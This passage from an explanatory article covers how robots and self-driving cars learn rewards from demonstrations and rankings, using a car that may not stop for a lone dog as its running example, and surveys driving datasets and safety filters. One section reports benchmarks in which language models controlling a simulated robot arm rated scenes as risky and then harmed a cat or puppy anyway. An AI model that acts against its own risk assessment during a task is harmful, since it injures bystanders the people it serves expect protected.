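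The robot therefore has to ask, and it uses a variance test to decide what to ask about. A feature's values should be similar across demonstrations if the teacher controls it and vary if the teacher neglects it. The threshold for high variance differs between features, so the researchers first simulated teachers who attended to each possible subset of features. This gave two reference distributions of variance for each feature, one for when teachers control it and one for when they ignore it. For each possible set of neglected features, the software multiplies the likelihoods of the observed variances, and it then selects the most probable set. The number of possible sets grows from 16 with four features to 256 with eight, so a language model, GPT-5.2, first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task.

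The robot then says it is uncertain how to handle a feature, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. When learning from the new demonstrations, the software assigns high attention to the laptop and low attention to everything else. For the original demonstrations, it does the reverse.

### The simulation and the user study

In simulation, a robot arm carried coffee past a laptop and a person. Four features mattered: the distances to the laptop, the person and the table, and the tilt of the cup. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five more in response to the robot's question. To score each learned reward, the researchers used it to pick the top 20 of 10,000 test trajectories, then measured the true reward of those 20.

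The method learned better rewards than asking about random features did in all four cases with one neglected feature, and came close to a version given the right answer. It also did better than random questions for all six pairs of neglected features, by varying amounts. Neglecting the table did little harm, because trajectories that did well on the other three features tended to stay near the table. The method matched or beat random questions in every case with four distracting objects added (an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker).

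The study with people tested only the question, because the researchers always supplied the correct neglected feature. Each participant taught a real arm in three ways: without guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after hearing which feature it was uncertain about. They gave 216 demonstrations in total. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward's performance changed as follows:

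| What participants received | Change in performance |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| A view of the robot's current behaviour | −0.016 |
| The name of the uncertain feature | +0.021 |
| The same, with all features given equal attention in learning | −0.017 |

The gain was about two points out of a hundred, and it depended on the attention levels. People who heard "laptop" concentrated on the laptop and became less careful about the other features, which an ordinary algorithm can wrongly treat as a change in what they wanted. When the researchers applied the special attention levels to all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. But the question was still needed to identify which feature should get the extra attention. Workload scores were similar in all three conditions, and only five of the 12 participants liked the named feature best.

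People also differed in how they interpreted a named feature. Some took uncertainty about the laptop as a request to keep as far from it as possible, while others demonstrated a safe working distance and went closer than before. Similarly, a driver told that a car is uncertain about dogs could stop well short of one or creep past it.

### Features that hardly vary

The variance test can fail completely on a feature such as the number of times the car drives on when it meets a dog without a person. If the recordings contain no such dog, the count is zero on every trip, so its variance is also zero. The test treats low variance as a sign of careful control, so it would class this feature as well specified, and the car would not ask about it.

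It could even do so with great confidence. Suppose the variance of ten demonstrations follows a chi-squared distribution with nine degrees of freedom, and a neglected feature typically has four times the variance of a controlled one. As the observed variance approaches zero, the odds in favour of "controlled" approach 4⁴·⁵, or 512 to 1. If the simulator used to produce the reference distributions also lacked lone dogs, both distributions would be concentrated at zero and the test would provide no information.

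Merker and colleagues list features that "remain constant, rare, or difficult to exercise" among the causes of poor demonstrations, but their test flags only features that vary a lot. It is therefore suited to demonstrations from a distracted teacher, but not to those from a street without lone dogs. They note that the test assumes the features vary independently, but dogs that always accompany people violate this assumption. They also note that their experiments used a fixed set of objects, and a dog that turns up alone violates that condition.

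Counting opportunities as well as outcomes would help. A driver who has never kept driving towards a lone dog has shown control if they have met 500 of them, but not if they have met none.

If the car asked about dogs, the driver would have to find a lone dog, stage an encounter with one, or answer in words. Merker and colleagues suggest a version in which the robot first asks whether a feature matters at all. For dogs, that answer would be more useful than another drive.

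### Can a language model's common sense fill the gap?

A modern language model can infer that cars should stop for dogs with little or no help from a driver. In the earlier calculation, the designer gave R3 a high probability before seeing any data. A language model could do this instead, and do it for thousands of features that no designer would list.

Several robot experiments support this hope. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025), the software recognises that a feature is missing and defines it without human help. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer the purpose behind demonstrations. Otherwise, a robot shown how to keep coffee away from a laptop might learn "avoid laptops" when the person meant to keep liquids away from anything that water could damage. In a new scene, the model matches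 unfamiliar objects to familiar ones with the same role. In tests with more than 50 unseen objects, this approach picked the preferred trajectory more often than the next best method, by 7% in two simple tasks and 20% in two harder ones. In the car example, the inferred purpose might be "don't hit living things", which covers a lone dog.

But it might equally be "don't hit pedestrians" or "don't hit anything". Amin and colleagues report that the level of generality can vary unpredictably, and that their system doesn't calibrate its confidence or abstain when uncertain. The model's choice among R1, R3 and R4 is an assumption.

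People can correct such a choice if they see its effects. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), when a person sees the arm pass too close to a laptop and says so, a language model adds the laptop as a feature, widens that feature to all electronics and drops features that no longer matter. In a navigation test that required only widening, this method scored 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.59 for a method that can only add features. According to the paper, the model's common sense works for widely held preferences but "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones". Somebody would also have to see the car mishandle a lone dog before correcting it, at least in simulation.

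Rankings can also correct a reward written by a language model. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, had GPT-5 write a starting reward and then learned a correction from rankings. In simulated manipulation tasks, every starting reward they tried beat learning from rankings alone, and GPT-5's gave the highest success rate and the fastest learning. But a four-legged robot learned to walk more slowly with GPT-5's reward than with a simple hand-written one. The method could recover even from a reversed starting reward, but without rankings that involve a lone dog, it would leave the language model's assumption about lone dogs in place.

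*QuickLAP* (2025) explicitly builds the assumption into the prior over the reward. A language model labels features 0 or 1 for relevance, and these labels alter the prior before the software combines it with the person's correction.

A model can also identify a danger and still fail to act on it. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 current models on 91 dangerous household scenes, some with a kitten or a puppy. When asked directly, ten of the models rated more than 87% of the instructions as risky. When the same models controlled a simulated robot arm, only two refused in more than 70% of episodes. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, rated closing a microwave door near a cat as risky and planned to keep clear of the cat, but then hit it with the door. Harm was most frequent when only the image revealed the danger, as would be the case for a car approaching a lone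 dog. In about half of the harmful episodes, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard.

The models ran with reasoning set to low and no safety instructions, so they may be capable of better. Even so, *EmbodiSafety* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra mishandled 27.1% of one class of tasks after correctly identifying both the risk and the type of response needed.

These results count against leaving the decision to a language model while the robot is moving. They count less against Masked IRL or the relevance filter, which ask the model an explicit question beforehand. Chang and colleagues got good answers this way, but explicit questions don't always work. *GuardianBench* (2026) paired a safe and an unsafe instruction for the same scene, and its main group of models judged both correctly in only 24.1% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from independent coin flips. The models tended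 to approve both instructions because they missed the detail that made one dangerous.

A language model's assumption about dogs on a road is very probably right, and a car that uses it is safer than one that breaks a four-way tie at random. But the recordings can't confirm the assumption, so it is safer to have the model propose features and scenes, and then have people confirm the ones that would change how the car drives. Asking someone whether the car should stop for a dog without an owner takes a few seconds and doesn't require a real dog.

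The relevance filter in Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying would need a different default on a road. It prompts GPT-5.2 to label a feature 0 whenever its importance is unclear, which avoids unnecessary questions about forks and markers. On a road, the unclear cases would include pigeons and cardboard boxes, where the model's labels are least reliable and a person's answer would be most useful.

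## Driving data: how often animals appear and what the rankings cover

The dog scene depends on two assumptions, that recordings of ordinary driving rarely show an animal and that they almost never show one without a person. Public driving datasets can be used to test the first, but they are less useful for the second because of how annotators label them.

### Animals in the labels

One of the most widely used datasets is nuScenes, which the self-driving company nuTonomy, later called Motional, recorded in Boston and Singapore. It has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. For every half second of driving, annotators drew boxes around the objects in view and gave each box one of 23 labels. A summary of the dataset, *NuScenes Dataset*, lists the number of boxes for each label, including these:

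| Label | Boxes | Share of all boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 493,322 | 42.3% |
| Adult pedestrian | 208,240 | 17.9% |
| Debris | 3,016 | 0.26% |
| Child | 2,066 | 0.18% |
| Animal | 787 | 0.07% |
| Ambulance | 49 | Under 0.01% |

There are about 265 boxes around adults for every box around an animal. The 787 animal boxes also represent far fewer than 787 animals, because an animal that stays in view for ten seconds gets 20 boxes. Together, these boxes amount to about six and a half minutes of a single animal in view. If each animal had stayed in view for a whole scene, there would be only about 20 animals. Most probably left sooner, so the real number is likely to be higher.

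These counts don't measure how often a driver meets an animal, because the team selected the scenes, partly to include rare objects. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team also discarded any box with no lidar or radar points inside it, since the object was probably hidden or far away. A distant cat could therefore be missing from the data. The boxes for the remaining animals contain an average of only seven lidar points, compared with ten for an adult and 77 for a car.

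The labels do not separate a dog on a lead from a dog on its own, or a dog from any other animal. Annotators recorded whether bicycles and motorcycles had a rider (7,331 boxes had one and 17,345 did not), but they recorded nothing similar for animals. Because every box has a position, a short program could recover some of this information by counting the animals with no pedestrian within five metres. Many of these animals would probably be on the pavement, though, where they are of little use for learning when a car should stop.

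Researchers often remove the few animal labels in driving data. *nuScenes* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, excluded labels with fewer than 10,000 boxes from its object detection challenge, including animals, wheelchairs, pushchairs, ambulances and debris. A companion dataset, nuImages, has 93,000 labelled pictures from a much wider range of drives. Fong and colleagues say that the team chose about three quarters of these pictures because they were difficult for an object detector, with a focus on rare classes "like bicycles". *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023), a later comparison of detectors, used nuImages but deleted the animal label because animals were so rare.

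This is reasonable when the aim is to compare detectors, since a score based on a few animals would be unreliable. It matters more if a car's reward depends on the detector's output. If the detector has no label for animals, the reward has no feature for dogs. R3, the intended reward, which covers both pedestrians and dogs, then becomes identical to R1, which covers only pedestrians, so no ranking can distinguish them.

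Other datasets keep more detail. Waymo labels 100,000 images from its Open Dataset with 28 categories, including "Ground Animal" and "Bird". Separate labels would let a designer treat a dog differently from a sparrow, but they would be less useful for the duck in Austin, a bird that was walking on the ground. Neither category records whether a person was with the animal.

### What people have compared

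To learn how a car should respond to a dog, a learner needs people's judgments of how cars drove, not just a box around the dog. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, found no public data of such judgments for driving, so they collected their own. They showed 65 people pairs of simulated drives through the same traffic situation and asked which was more reasonable. The dataset has 1,682 pairs from 92 situations, with an average of 24 answers per pair. In 45% of the pairs, more than nine in ten people chose the same drive. In 11%, the majority was 60% or less.

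Helou and colleagues scored each drive on how badly it broke each of 14 rules, such as keeping clear of pedestrians or staying in lane. One of their models, a logistic regression, used the difference between two drives' scores to learn a weight for each rule. This is the linear ranking model from the earlier sections, with 14 features. It predicted the preferred drive in 79.1% of pairs from situations that were not in its training data. The median annotator agreed with the combined verdict 84.1% of the time.

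The logistic regression still made a serious error on one pair of drives. The car hit a pedestrian in one drive and another vehicle in the other. Of 34 people, 29 preferred the drive that hit the vehicle, but the model ranked the one that hit the pedestrian higher. So did a random forest, the most accurate model that Helou and colleagues list in detail.

Part of the reason may be that the features occur together. A car that hits a pedestrian has also come too close to one, and Helou and colleagues note that violations of these rules are correlated. Pedestrian collisions were also uncommon in the data, and the videos did not always show clearly whether one had happened. Helou and colleagues do not establish which of these caused the error. Their hand-written priority list, which puts collisions with people above everything else, ranked the pair correctly. Its overall accuracy was 78.9% on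 the pairs it could compare, about the same as the regression's.

The simulated weather was always sunny, and the roads had no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. None of the 14 rules mentions animals, so a car that hit a dog would break no collision rule unless the dog counted as a "vulnerable road user".

A newer dataset, *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), comes much closer to covering the missing scenes. It contains 4,021 short recordings of rare situations from Waymo's driving logs. To measure how rare these situations were, the team searched 6.4 million miles of driving. Automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly one mile in every 3,100 searched, for all kinds of rare situation combined. Animals on the road are only part of one category, so they must be rarer still, apart from any encounters the automatic rules missed.

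That category, "Foreign Object Debris", also includes furniture, broken glass and flooded roads, and is one of the three largest of the 11 categories. Each recording gets only one category, so a scene with a person and a dog could be filed here or under "Pedestrians". The categories alone therefore don't show how many animals appeared by themselves.

For each recording, a rater finds the moment when a driving decision is needed. A model proposes up to 64 possible trajectories for the next five seconds, and software reduces them to a small, varied set. The rater picks three, at least one of which must be acceptable, and scores each from 0 to 10. Because no car has to drive these trajectories, a rater can give a low score to one that heads toward a dog without anyone staging a dangerous trip.

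Waymo has released these scores for 479 recordings, which gives at most 1,437 ranked pairs. Each recording lasts 20 seconds, so a person could watch them all in under three hours and count the lone dogs. If there are a few, the dataset already contains rankings that contradict R1.

Unlike error-free rankings, the scores also imply how much each fault matters. A trajectory starts with 10 points and loses two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when several faults occur together. Driving at a dog might lose four points, two for safety and two for reacting late, while stopping for a plastic bag might lose one. With those penalties as its reward, a car should stop for an object that could be either only if the chance that it is a dog is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The threshold was 9% with the penalties in the earlier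 illustration.

Xu and colleagues also use the ratings to score new driving software. A planned trajectory gets the rating of the human-rated trajectory it resembles, reduced if the match is poor, but the score is never below 4. A plan that resembles a trajectory rated 0 therefore scores the same as a harmless plan that resembles none of the three rated trajectories. This matters little for a leaderboard but more when the score becomes a reward, as it did for Poutine, the highest-scoring entry that Xu and colleagues describe. Such a reward does not distinguish a clumsy manoeuvre from a collision when both would otherwise score below 4.

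### Scoring by rule

Human ratings are slow to collect, so some researchers generate ratings by computer instead. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 200,000 samples, each with a trajectory and scores on seven measures. For every camera image, the software gathers trajectories from the human driver's recorded trip, a library of other movements, and planning programs. Many of the added trajectories are deliberately bad. About 30% of all the trajectories ignore the navigation command, and others crash or leave the road.

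If every driver in a dataset stops for a lone dog, these additions can supply the worse trip that a ranking needs. But they only change how the car moves through a recorded scene, so they cannot add a dog to an image without one.

The scores come from rules and a language model, not from people comparing trips. Five of the measures combine into a total:

score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12.

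Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and a collision that scores 0 makes the total 0. The rules can register collisions only with objects marked in the dataset. The images come from nuPlan, an earlier driving dataset. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) reports that software labelled the vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists in a Las Vegas portion of nuPlan.

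Suppose an image shows a lone dog that has no bounding box. A trajectory straight through the dog gets full marks on every measure, for a total of 1. A trajectory that stops might score 0.2 for progress, for a total of (1 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.67. The rules would then rank driving through the dog above stopping. This is worse than having no ranking, because a learner trained on that label will move towards R1. The language model might recognise the dog, but its score covers only red lights and solid lane markings.

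Chen and colleagues trained a small model to predict the scores from the image. It judged collisions correctly 80.6% of the time, more often than any general-purpose model they tested. They then used it as a reward to train driving software in a simulator. The software's driving score rose from 40.2 to 51.4, compared with 55.0 when the reward came from the exact rules. Adding the model's scores for legality and following commands to the exact rules raised the driving score to 57.1.

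Comfort fell at the same time, from 42.9 to 19.2 with the learned reward. Almost every trajectory in the dataset has a perfect comfort score, so the model had few examples of discomfort to learn from. That cannot fully explain the drop, because comfort fell further, to 14.8, with the exact rules. Comfort has a low weight in the formula, which may have made it worth accepting lower comfort for gains elsewhere in the score.

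A hand-written reward can include an outcome and still give it a badly wrong weight. Knox and colleagues reviewed reward functions for driving and could calculate totals for nine of them. Seven gave a higher total to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked. They also calculated the crash rate above which each reward would score not driving higher than driving. Even the lowest of these rates was about 2,000 times their rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

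All nine reward functions were for research, and one was for a racing game, but they suggest that a reward function would still need much more work after adding a term for dogs. Knox and colleagues propose separate collision penalties for harm to humans and animals, damage to other objects, and repairs to the car. A penalty based only on repairs would be almost zero for hitting a cat.

They also consider expressing every outcome in money, so that designers could add outcomes up without choosing weights. The US Department of Transportation already had a figure for human deaths, $11.6 million in 2020, for valuing small reductions in risk. A designer would need a comparable figure for a dog, and its owner might not accept the market price.

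### A safety filter in front of a learned reward

Designers can also handle some decisions without the learned reward. Phan-Minh and colleagues did this in DriveIRL, which Motional tested on the Las Vegas Strip. A hand-written program generates 50 to 150 trajectories, a hand-written filter removes the unsafe ones, and a neural network scores the rest. The network learned to score trajectories by inverse reinforcement learning from about 556 hours of human driving.

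The filter tests each trajectory by assuming that the car follows it for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², while the vehicles around it brake harder, at 3.5 m/s². If the gap to whatever is ahead falls below 1.5 metres, the filter rejects the trajectory, and the network cannot select it however highly it would have scored.

Phan-Minh and colleagues compared the planner with and without the filter in simulations based on recorded traffic. They also tested a standard hand-written rule for following the car in front.

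| Planner | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with filter | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.971 | 0.815 |
| DriveIRL without filter | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.986 | 0.830 |
| Car-following rule | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.987 | 0.898 |

The filter reduced collisions and tailgating but also slightly reduced progress and comfort. The other vehicles in the simulation replayed their recorded movements and could not react, so some of the collisions might not have happened on a real road.

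Filtering also mattered during training, because the network learns from the proposed trajectory closest to the human's, and that trajectory is sometimes unsafe even though the human's was not. Leaving unsafe trajectories in at this stage raised the collision rate from 0.1% to 3.6%.

On the Strip, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles without the filter, and the safety operator took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the test rules required it. These distances are too short to show a difference in safety.

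A filter of this kind removes the need to infer from data that collisions are bad. In the dog scene, it would stop a car with R1 from driving into a lone dog if the car tracked the dog as an obstacle. But if the software tracked only the three kinds of road user labelled in the training data, the filter would not check for the dog. If it tracked every object, the filter would reject trajectories over a plastic bag, and the car would behave as if it had R4, with the problems of needless stopping described earlier. The engineers would still have to decide by hand which objects count, because the rankings did not settle this.

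The features of DriveIRL's learned reward have a similar effect. They include the time until a collision with another road user and the distance to the one ahead, with no separate feature for each kind of road user. If the car tracked a dog as a road user, the dog would almost certainly affect the reward, because the features would apply to it much as they do to anything else in the way. Coarse features can therefore prevent R1, but they also make it impossible for the reward to score hitting a bag above hitting a dog.

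The filter also doesn't determine choices among safe trajectories, such as how slowly to pass a dog on the pavement. Those choices depend on the learned reward, which depends on whose driving it was learned from. According to Koev's master's thesis, *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (2026), when a dataset mixes considerate and aggressive drivers in equal numbers, the learned reward may settle on either style or switch between them during training. Koev adds a term that lets the designer choose the style, and it worked in simulation. Drivers who differ in whether they slow down for dogs would create the same problem, even if dogs appeared often in the dataset.

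### What collisions with animals can show

A car that hits an animal may have failed at any of four steps, and only one of them concerns the reward. For a car that plans in separate steps, as DriveIRL does, an investigator could look for these signs in the log:

| Failure | What the log would show |
|---|---|
| Detecting the animal | No object where the animal was, or one with the wrong label |
| Predicting its movement | The animal, with a forecast path that stayed clear of the car |
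| Stopping in time | A correct forecast and hard braking, but too little distance |
| Valuing the animal | A correct forecast and enough distance, but a higher score for driving on than for stopping |

The known collisions are hard to place in this table. The Waymo car that killed a dog in San Francisco in 2023 had detected it, so the first step did not fail completely. Waymo said the car could not avoid the dog, which points to the third step. Public reports do not show which step failed when a Waymo car hit an unleashed dog in November 2025. After an Avride car killed a duck in Austin in 2026, a resident said the car never slowed down. That makes a late attempt to brake hard unlikely, but the car may have failed to detect the duck, predicted that she would move away, or assigned her no value.

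An animal can appear too close for a car to stop, whatever reward the car uses. The hardest braking among DriveIRL's proposed trajectories is 5 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 19 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If a dog runs out 15 metres ahead, even a car with the intended reward will hit it unless the car can steer around it.

The reward can still contribute to a collision earlier, by affecting the car's speed. A reward that gives weight to dogs favors slowing down beside a park where they run loose, and R1 does not. After a collision, the log of a car with R1 would show a correct forecast, full braking and too little room to stop, which looks like bad luck. To find the cause, an investigator would have to ask why the car was going so fast.

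The table is also less useful for newer systems that turn camera images directly into a driving plan, like those tested on Waymo's rare situations, because they may have no separate forecast or score to inspect. An engineer could instead replay the scene in simulation with a small child in the dog's place, moving the same way. If the car stops for the child and not for the dog, distance was not the problem. The engineer would then have to check that the car recognised both equally well before blaming the reward.
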